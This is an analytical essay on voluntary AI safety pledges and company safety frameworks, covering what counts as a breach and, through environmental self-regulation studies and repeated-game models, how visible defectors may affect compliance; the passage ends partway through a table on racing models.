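# Voluntary safety commitments among AI developers and the effect of visible defectors

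## What AI developers have promised and what counts as a breach

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have made a series of public promises about safety. Some are pledges, which several companies sign jointly, usually at a government's invitation. Others are safety frameworks, in which a single company publishes its own rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards they need. Both began as voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. This has raised concerns about how long they can last, because if one company breaks its promises and gets ahead by doing so, the others may conclude that keeping theirs is a mistake. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what the companies promised and what counts as a breach.

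### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from seven companies, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Some are much firmer than others. The companies promised to red-team new models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new release. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They agreed only to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and each other. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, and build systems that help with problems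 like cancer and climate change, though a breach of that last commitment would be hard to identify.

The commitments were also narrower than they sound, because those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model that the signing company itself had produced (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The signatories intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The later repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not end the commitments.

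The second pledge came out of a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory's main obligation, which was new, was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do when a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Sixteen companies signed at the summit, and the news service MLex (2025) reported four more the following February.

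| Pledge | Signed | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
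| Seoul | February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies appear under both pledges. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Seoul one, and Apple only the White House one.

Neither pledge carried a penalty. Wang and colleagues add that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies' conduct or report on it to the public. The White House text described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), welcomed the Seoul pledge but insisted that regulation would have to accompany it. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice have since given safety frameworks some legal force. Companies still make voluntary commitments, however. Six company leaders signed a further accord at the White House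 in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### How a safety framework works

A framework is a conditional promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes developers committing in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

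A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help toward creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI must protect such a model with security controls that meet its High standard and, before releasing it outside the company, add safeguards against misuse that also meet its High standard. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

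At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. So the company that wrote the threshold also judges whether its model has crossed it. The Seoul pledge allows this, since signatories promised to continue only if they themselves assess that the remaining risk is acceptable.

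Other companies' frameworks differ in how much they promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, counted twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for later updates.

### Four kinds of conduct

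People use "breaking a pledge" for at least four different things, only some of which are breaches, meaning failures to keep a promise still in force.

The clearest breach is when a company does not do what it promised. xAI had committed to publishing a framework by February 2025. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it published a draft that month made up largely of placeholders, and a more complete version only in August. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI, were still missing from METR's list in December 2025.

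A breach is harder to establish when a developer reads its commitment narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High in cybersecurity. For that rating the *Preparedness Framework* lists, among other things, safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) where the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. The document gives this reading some support, because its description of the cybersecurity risk mentions long-range autonomy. But the list of safeguards next to it contains no such condition, and two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the language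 was clear. If they are right, OpenAI breached its commitment. No independent body could have settled the matter before the release. This is a large part of the problem with narrow readings, because it lets the company continue to believe, or at least maintain, that it kept its word.

A company can also change its promise openly. The Seoul signatories reserved this right from the start by stating that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they announce the changes and give reasons. A company that rewrites its framework and explains why may therefore still be complying with the terms of the Seoul pledge. This flexibility presumably has a limit, since it covers how companies achieve the pledge's outcomes, and a framework with no thresholds would be hard to reconcile with those outcomes. The best-known revision so far is Anthropic's removal, in February 2026, of its commitment to pause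 development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

Not every revision weakens a commitment, though, so one has to read what changed before calling it a retreat. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same announcement introduced stricter monitoring and a pause in some training. The timing could still invite suspicion, because OpenAI already thought that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it confirmed two weeks later in *Path to Astra* that the model had.

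Companies that never signed the Seoul pledge cannot breach it, whatever they do about safety frameworks, but they can still compete with the companies that signed it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance are not on the Seoul list, though Zhang and colleagues note that all four signed a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024, which includes promises on testing before release.

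### Why the difference matters

Openly revising a commitment is far more honest than quietly breaching it, though not necessarily harmless. When a company announces a change, customers, governments and rivals know where they stand, and its remaining promises keep some of their value. Quietly ignoring a rule makes all the company's other statements harder to believe.

However, a breach and a public revision of a commitment may have much the same effect on a rival deciding how careful to be. If a competitor stops running a slow and expensive test, the rival faces a faster competitor whether the test lapsed in secret or after a public explanation, although the rival may never learn of a secret lapse. A revision may even be the easier example to follow, because it is public, comes with reasons that another company can borrow, and breaks no promise, which leaves less to condemn. But a visible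 breach may show other companies that they can break a promise without consequences, which a revision cannot show. Evidence is needed to determine which of these effects is stronger, and the answer could differ between companies that comply out of a sense of obligation and those that comply because they expect the others to.

Companies that never signed a pledge can put the same commercial pressure on signatories as a signatory that breaks it. But their conduct doesn't show that signatories' promises are worthless, because these companies made no promises. If a signatory loosens its rules to keep up with a company that never signed, the problem is the pledge's limited membership, and better policing of signatories would not have helped.

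### The claim as a chain

The worry stems from what economists call free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without bearing the cost. A company pays for its own safety precautions, but much of the benefit goes to everyone. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If it prevents a disaster, OpenAI's competitors will also avoid the public anger and emergency laws that might have followed, without having paid for any of the monitoring. Gallagher makes the competitive argument that a company that pauses while others race ahead will always be at a disadvantage.

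A visible defector is a signatory whose breach the other signatories can see. Some visible defectors are also free riders, but a company can free ride unnoticed, and a visible breach, such as publishing a framework six months late, can save it almost nothing.

The claim has five steps, any of which could fail: companies sign, one breaches, the others find out, the company in breach gains, and the others follow.

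If a company has promised only what it was going to do anyway, a rival's breach gives it little reason to stop. OpenAI adopted its framework months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there cannot have produced the framework, although it may help keep it in place. Wang and colleagues want signatories to report on each commitment six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise made a difference.

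A developer commits a breach only when it breaks a definite promise. Skipping a test that its framework requires before release would be a breach. Doing little to "work toward" information sharing probably would not. A rule that the developer has withdrawn no longer binds it.

The other signatories then have to learn what happened and regard it as a breach. They can easily spot a missing report, but not weak security around model weights. Under the Seoul text, companies may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. Even when the other signatories know what happened, they may accept an excuse that critics reject.

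The breach has to benefit the company, or at least appear to rivals to have done so. Releasing a model earlier or using less computing must outweigh any loss of customers, staff or goodwill with governments. Success after a breach is weak evidence that the breach helped, since a company with a very good model might have done just as well while keeping its promises.

The other companies' response is probably the hardest link to establish, because they must loosen their own conduct *because of* what the defector did. AI companies share investors, governments and technical surprises, so several can relax their rules in the same year without reacting to one another. The order of events helps to distinguish reaction from coincidence, as do the reasons companies give, although "our competitors made us" is a convenient reason to give. Low compliance alone does not establish a collapse, since Wang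 and colleagues' average score of 53% for the White House signatories could also arise if many of the companies had never got round to complying. Nor does a single imitator amount to unravelling, in which each breach makes further ones more likely until few companies comply. Rivals could instead keep their rules and advertise the fact, or press for a law that binds the defector too.

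## Why a pledge can attract companies that will not keep it

A company may break a pledge because its circumstances or leaders have changed, or because it never intended to do much. Signing brings some goodwill from customers, staff and governments even if the company does nothing more. A badge with weak checks therefore tends to attract the companies least likely to deserve it, a problem economists call adverse selection. If this happened with the AI pledges, some signatories were never going to comply, whether or not a rival broke its pledge first.

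### When outsiders can learn something from a promise

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when an act can reveal something that outsiders cannot observe. His main example was education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can identify the able ones even if the course taught them nothing useful. This works when the reward for having a degree justifies the effort and expense for able people but not for everyone else. The two groups then behave differently, which economists call separation, and the degree is a costly signal, meaning an act that is not worth copying for people who lack the quality it signals.

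Suppose the badge of being a signatory is worth 10 to any company and signing costs 1. Keeping the promise costs a careful company another 4, because it already does much of the work, and a careless company another 15. If companies could get the badge only by complying, it would meet Spence's condition, because the total cost would be 5 for the careful company and 16 for the careless one, with the reward of 10 in between. But a company gets this badge as soon as it signs, so the careless company can sign, do nothing else and gain 9. Both kinds of company therefore sign, and outsiders cannot use the badge to tell them apart. Even the careful company would gain 9 instead of 5 by breaking its promise, so it complies only if it has some other reason to.

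If a company that signs and breaks its promise has a chance *p* of being caught and then faces a penalty *F*, it gains 9 − *pF* on average. The careless company stays out only if *pF* exceeds 9. With a 30% chance of detection, the penalty must be above 30, or three times what the badge is worth. The careful company gains 5 by complying, so it prefers to comply once *pF* exceeds 4. At the same chance of detection, that requires a penalty of about 13.

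| Penalty, with a 30% chance of detection | Average gain from signing and breaking the promise | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Signs, and complies only out of conviction | Signs and breaks its promise |
| 20 | 3 | Signs and complies | Signs and breaks its promise |
| 40 | −3 | Signs and complies | Stays out |

A penalty of 20 improves the careful company's conduct, but outsiders still see two identical badges.

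Many programmes can expel members but cannot fine them. A company that loses the badge loses 10, so in this example expulsion keeps the careless company out only if the chance of detection is above 90%. But a public expulsion would probably do more damage than the loss of the badge alone, because customers who had never asked whether the company was a member would hear that it had been expelled.

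The badge will presumably also lose value once outsiders realise that careless companies have signed. A careful company that insists on keeping its word has no reason to stay once the badge is worth less than 5, whereas a careless one stays as long as it is worth more than 1. The pledge could therefore lose its best members first, much as owners of good used cars leave a market when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and offer a low price for all of them.

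### Why a higher entry fee is not enough

Some groups keep free riders out by demanding a lot of everyone who joins. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone used this idea to explain why certain religious groups require unusual clothes or diets and discourage contact with outsiders, even though these sacrifices seem to benefit nobody. He argued that a congregation depends on its members' enthusiasm, and that people who enjoy the company and support but contribute little make it less rewarding for the rest. Heavy demands put off the half-hearted. They also make members more active by leaving them fewer attractive things to do elsewhere.

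A pledge cannot get the same effect just by making it more expensive to sign. In the example, a careful company that means to comply would pay up to 6 to sign, while a careless company that does not mean to comply would pay up to 10, so a rising fee would drive out the careful company first. Sacrifices work in Iannaccone's congregations because committed members get more out of belonging. A pledge would need to require a sacrifice that is easier for careful companies to make. Opening records to an inspector could plausibly work, since it would be a nuisance to a careful company but a serious risk to one that has neglected safety.

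Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members pay for something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air, and in return they share a good name that non-members cannot use. One member's use of the name leaves it available to the others, although it no longer distinguishes anyone once everybody has joined. To do any good, the club has to attract enough members and make them follow its rules. These aims partly conflict, because stricter rules make membership more expensive. A government that wants a long list of signatories on the day of a summit therefore has a reason to favour attracting members over enforcing the rules.

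### Responsible Care

The chemical industry ran a programme of this kind for more than a decade with almost no enforcement. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt it. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

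The codes required companies to take certain actions but did not specify the results they had to achieve. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members set their own targets and judged their own progress, as AI developers do under the Seoul pledge. Each year they reported this progress to the association in a document signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

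King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, so that a company would not look dirty merely because it was large or made a dirty product.

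Members were dirtier than comparable non-members, as adverse selection predicts. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. But most of the 1990 members had not chosen Responsible Care separately, because they already belonged to a trade association that then adopted it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out, although the tendency was weaker. Dirty companies may have joined because they had the most to learn from the others, rather than to deceive. King and Lenox also mention that members may simply have reported their emissions more accurately.

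Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that members did not improve faster. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone looking only at members' falling emissions could easily have thought the programme was working. After 1990, non-members rather than members sped up their improvement. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

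These results mix adverse selection, which concerns who joins, with moral hazard, which here means that companies make less effort once membership protects them from criticism. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to isolate the effect of membership itself, using records of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relied on companies joining as a whole. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may become more likely to join, but this pressure should not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Differences in membership that stem from pressure on a company's other plants can therefore show how membership affects a plant, provided that cleaner methods do not spread between the company's plants.

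*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study covering 2,735 plants, found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, they polluted 7–9% more for their size. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so on those estimates membership would have cancelled roughly a year's progress. This is more worrying than King and Lenox's finding about who joined, because it implies that screening out the dirtiest applicants would not have been enough.

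*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership in Responsible Care did reduce accidents, which the codes also covered. This may be because an accident is hard to hide and expensive for the company that has it, whereas ordinary emissions mostly harm other people. If so, members followed the parts of the programme that served their own interests.

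The trade association later tightened the rules. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. The poor results on pollution all predate compulsory certification, so they are evidence only about a pledge without outside checks.

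### Do the careful members leave?

King and Lenox found no sign of clean companies leaving Responsible Care, or of dirty ones rushing in after it started, even though careful companies might be expected to give up a badge that careless members devalue. The membership grew from 130 to 160 companies in their data without changing much in character.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, suggests that very large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont suffered so much from the industry's poor reputation that improving it was worthwhile even while others did nothing. They also knew that the programme would probably collapse without them. A weak pledge can therefore last a long time with a few serious members and many idle ones. This makes unravelling less likely than in the simple model, but it also lets a pledge look more effective than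 it is.

Lenox also reports a 2003 comparison, which he made with Nash, of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, unlike the less successful ones. This fits the arithmetic above, at least if expulsion harmed those companies more than the badge benefited them. But the comparison covers only four programmes, which also differed in other ways, and Lenox himself presents the link with expulsion as speculation.

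### Companies that join late

Some programmes attract serious companies at first and less serious ones later. The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Each company chose its own commitment and could leave at any time, and the department did not penalise those that missed their targets. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2009). Of these, 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined.

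The early joiners cut their emissions per unit of electricity by an estimated 14.1% relative to non-participants. The late joiners did no better than non-participants. For all participants together, the estimated reduction was 1.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 14.1% figure depends on a model of which companies were likely to join, so its exact size is less certain than the difference between the groups.

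The two groups differed before they signed. Early joiners were more visible, had already spent more on pollution controls, and operated in states whose representatives in Congress voted for stricter environmental laws. They had helped write the rules, and the government had suggested that they might receive credit for their reductions under a future law. Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the companies that never joined.

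Delmas and Montes-Sancho think that the late joiners wanted to be associated with the respectable companies already in the programme. Staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaigning organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined. In October 1996 the government announced that participants had promised almost half of the total cuts the United States had committed to. A company joining after that could reasonably assume nobody would notice if it contributed nothing.

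The United Nations Global Compact is a broader pledge, in which companies endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members have to report on their progress, but nobody checks whether they follow the principles. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members performed worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and the environment, and improved only on more superficial ones. Superficial measures are also the easiest for an outsider to observe, so a company that wants only the credit for joining would naturally start with them.

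### A programme with outside audits

Some voluntary programmes have had better results. One is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a facility manages its effects on the environment. Certified facilities must review their environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems, but the standard doesn't set limits on pollution. Setting up such a system and having an outsider audit it costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Facilities need a further audit every year to keep their certificates.

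Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They estimated that joining the certification program reduced the time a facility spent violating those rules by about 25 days a year. Before any statistical correction, certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit appears only after correcting for which facilities chose to join, so readers who distrust that correction should give the estimate less weight.

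They found that facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, while those that had always obeyed the rules or always broken them were the least likely. The best facilities perhaps had little to gain. For the worst, an audit was risky as well as expensive, because it could uncover violations that regulators might then punish. This is close to what Spence's condition requires, since the cost of joining was highest for the companies with the worst records.

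ISO 14001 had no obvious way of punishing members that ignored its rules, apart from the audits needed to renew a certificate. Potoski and Prakash suspect that the audits prevented deliberate shirking while the management system dealt with violations caused by ignorance, but they did not test either explanation directly. They also measured compliance with the law, whereas the studies of Responsible Care measured emissions, so we cannot attribute the whole difference in results to auditing. Still, auditing is the most obvious difference between the two programmes, and the theory gives a good reason to expect it to matter.

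### How cheap it was to sign the AI pledges

Both AI pledges are more like Responsible Care before its reform than like ISO 14001, because developers could sign without passing an audit and neither text provided for expelling a signatory. OpenAI already had a safety framework, so the main new obligation in the Seoul pledge required almost no extra work from it. A company without a framework could get the same publicity by promising to write one within nine months.

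The Seoul promise was to halt work on any model that no safeguard could make safe enough. Keeping it might cost a leading developer a fortune, but only if the developer itself judged that a model had reached that point. A company that did not take the promise seriously could therefore sign without expecting to lose anything, while a company that did had to consider what it might have to give up later. Commitments like this can deter sincere companies more than insincere ones, which is the opposite of what a costly signal should do.

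The promise to publish a framework was better designed in this respect, because anybody can see whether a company has published one. A company that broke the promise was almost certain to be detected, but the penalty was uncertain. Some of the eight signatories missing from METR's list may have signed in good faith and fallen behind, but their absence suggests that embarrassment alone was too weak a penalty, at least for companies that are not constantly in the news.

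There are also reasons to doubt that the AI pledges especially attracted the worst companies. Governments invited the signatories, presumably for their importance, so companies could not opt in as freely as they could with ISO 14001. And if developers hoped mainly to discourage new laws, a careless company did not need to sign to benefit from the absence of those laws. The more defensible claim is that the pledges did little to keep careless companies out.

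Adverse selection predicts worse compliance among companies that signed later. By September 2023 the original seven White House signatories had given the commitments some prestige, and a company joining them could share it without having helped to negotiate the terms. Wang and colleagues found lower scores among the later White House signatories. But this group included companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business was not building the most capable general-purpose models. They might have scored badly because some commitments had little to do with their work, or because they had smaller safety teams. The Climate Challenge study is more persuasive on this point because Delmas and Montes-Sancho could measure how much each utility had invested before it joined. A similar test for AI would compare what each developer did about safety before and after signing.

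Such a comparison would also help to distinguish adverse selection from unravelling, since both can lower average compliance. If ten careful companies sign a pledge and comply, and ten careless companies sign a year later and do nothing, compliance falls from 100% to 50% even though no company has changed its behaviour. If the pledge were unravelling, some of the original ten would have begun to comply less after seeing others break it without consequences. An average across all signatories cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to follow the same companies over time, especially those that complied at the start.

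## How one company's breach changes what the others gain by complying

A company that signed a safety commitment in good faith still has to decide, year after year, whether to keep its precautions. Once a rival has dropped its own, the company may decide differently, depending on what it expects the others to do next. Economists study such decisions with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to each other's earlier choices.

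### Five companies and a pledge

Suppose five companies sign a pledge. A company loses 3 in each period it complies, but its compliance makes the industry safer, which is worth 1 to each of the five companies, including itself. If all five comply, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. A company that breaks its promise while the other four comply gains 4 and loses nothing. If no company complies, each has a net gain of 0.

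The five companies face the standard free-riding problem. In a single period, each does better by breaking its promise whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own compliance. Yet all five would rather everyone complied than nobody did.

Companies can have a reason to keep their promises if they expect to face the same choice again in future periods. Suppose all the companies stop complying for good as soon as they see a breach, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A company that breaks its promise then earns 4 once and nothing afterwards, while a company that complies earns 2 in every period. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next period's earnings relative to this period's. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts there will be a next period. Complying forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 −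 δ). This is at least 4 when δ is at least 1/2, so companies that care enough about the future keep their word without any law or regulator.

The threat is believable in one respect, since a company that kept complying alone would lose 2 per period. But carrying it out would hurt the companies that kept their promises as much as the one that didn't, because they cannot withhold the benefits of a safer industry from a single rival.

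### Carrying on without the defector

The other four companies can keep complying after a breach. Each then receives 4, gives up 3 and earns 1, which is less than before but more than the nothing they would earn if all of them stopped. Suppose they overlook the first defector but will all stop if anyone else follows. A second company that breaks its promise then earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, while complying is worth 1/(1 − δ), so the four will keep complying only if δ is at least 2/3. If they overlook two defectors, the remaining three earn 0 each, and complying is no longer worthwhile however much they care about the future.

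One visible defector therefore ends the pledge if δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, because in that range the pledge needs all five companies to continue. Above 2/3, it can survive one defector, but with much less room for another breach.

Tolerating a defector creates a problem, because the defector goes on earning 4 per period while the companies that keep their word earn 1. If everyone expected the first breach to go unpunished, all five companies would want to breach first. The four can tolerate a defector only if they regard it as a special case and don't expect the same leniency for themselves. The threat to abandon the pledge would best deter a first breach, but patient companies find it hard to make that threat convincing, because everyone can see that they would do better to keep complying after a breach.

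### Breaches that stay hidden

If a breach stays hidden for two periods, the defector earns 4 in each of them before the pledge collapses. The five companies then comply only if their discount factor δ is at least about 0.71 (δ² ≥ 1/2). If the breach stays hidden for four periods, δ must be at least about 0.84 (δ⁴ ≥ 1/2).

| Companies complying | Each earns | A new defector earns until discovered | δ needed if discovered after one period | After two | After four |
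|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Complying never pays | Never | Never |

The same condition limits how long a breach can go undetected. Five companies keep their word if profits when a breach is discovered would still count for at least half as much as profits today. For four companies, the figure is two-thirds. If a company weights next year's profits at 0.6 of this year's, five companies comply if a breach would be discovered within about 16 months, but four comply only if it would take no more than about nine and a half. So if the others tolerate one defector, they need to detect the next breach sooner.

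Secrecy can undermine a pledge before any company has visibly defected. Other companies can't copy a breach while it stays hidden, but companies that know they could hide a breach for a long time have more reason to commit one.

Companies may also see that something is wrong without knowing whether anyone has cheated. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) studies this problem among sellers who agree to keep prices high but are each tempted to undercut the others in secret. A seller that loses customers may have been cheated or may have been unlucky. Stigler concluded that policing such an agreement is a problem in the theory of information. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the seller to a dice player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20. With a fair die, a result at least that bad would happen about one time in twelve. Losing 400 of 1,000 rounds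 would be practically impossible with a fair die, but by then the cheat has had 1,000 rounds to profit from.

False alarms raise the δ needed to sustain a pledge. Suppose an apparent breach occurs with probability *q* when all five companies comply and *d* when one cheats. If the companies abandon the pledge after any apparent breach, complying is worthwhile only if δ is at least 1/(1 + *d* − 2*q*). When *d* is 60% and *q* is 10%, δ must be at least 0.71. If *q* rises to 25%, δ must be at least 0.91, and at 30% no δ is high enough. Complying can be worthwhile in this example only if cheating more than doubles the probability of an apparent breach.

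A cartel can reduce the damage by making punishment temporary. Whenever the market price falls sharply, its members start a price war of limited length and then return to the agreed price. They do this even though they know the price may have fallen for some other reason than cheating, because cheating would be profitable without these occasional price wars. AI developers could similarly relax a precaution for a few months after a suspicious event and then restore it, but a few months without safeguards could be much more dangerous than a few months of low prices.

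### When a company would rather comply if the others do

AI safety may be an assurance game rather than a free-rider problem if a disaster at any one company would ruin the whole industry. Suppose complying still costs 3, but the companies receive the benefit of 5 only if all of them comply. When the other four comply, a company earns 2 by complying and 0 by breaking its promise. If any of the other four breaks its promise, a company that complies loses 3. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could catch a hare alone.

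In this game, a company complies if it is at least 60% confident that all four of the others will. If it judges each of them separately and treats their choices as independent, it needs about 88% confidence in each. Compliance doesn't depend on the companies expecting a long future together, and no company gains by cheating while the others comply, but small doubts are enough to end the pledge. A visible breach therefore does damage by making the others less confident that everyone will comply, even if it was a mistake that made the defector no money. A credible explanation and a return to compliance could repair that damage. If the defector persists, the other four have no reason to continue, whereas in the free-riding game they might.

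*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a condition for when it is worthwhile for a company to cooperate, meaning to develop responsibly. Let *p* be the probability that the company gives to its rival cooperating. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it exploits a rival that cooperates, and *d* if neither cooperates. Cooperating is worthwhile if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Five things therefore favor cooperation: more trust, larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting others, and a worse outcome when everybody defects.

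A visible breach lowers *p*. If the defector also profits, the other companies may raise their estimate of *c*, which makes cooperation less attractive even towards rivals they still trust. A breach that ends in an accident could have the opposite effect by making everyone's defection look worse. Askell and colleagues point out that trust and distrust can each reinforce themselves, and that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

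Which game the companies are in depends on whether each would still hold back if it could race ahead while everyone else kept their word. Their leaders' statements do not settle this. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both indicated in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if all their rivals did. But companies tempted to free ride could sincerely say the same, since they too prefer universal compliance to none.

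In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the effect of one company's choice on the other's depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two companies advance until they choose to stop for good. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from further progress, a company prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The same companies could therefore face a free-riding problem at first and an assurance problem later.

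### Races in which safety slows companies down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race between teams of differing ability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others, which is how much it would mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, it would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster.

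Reducing enmity always makes the race safer, as does making skill matter more relative to risk-taking. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The formulas give the following risks at maximum enmity when abilities range from 0 to 2.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
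| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
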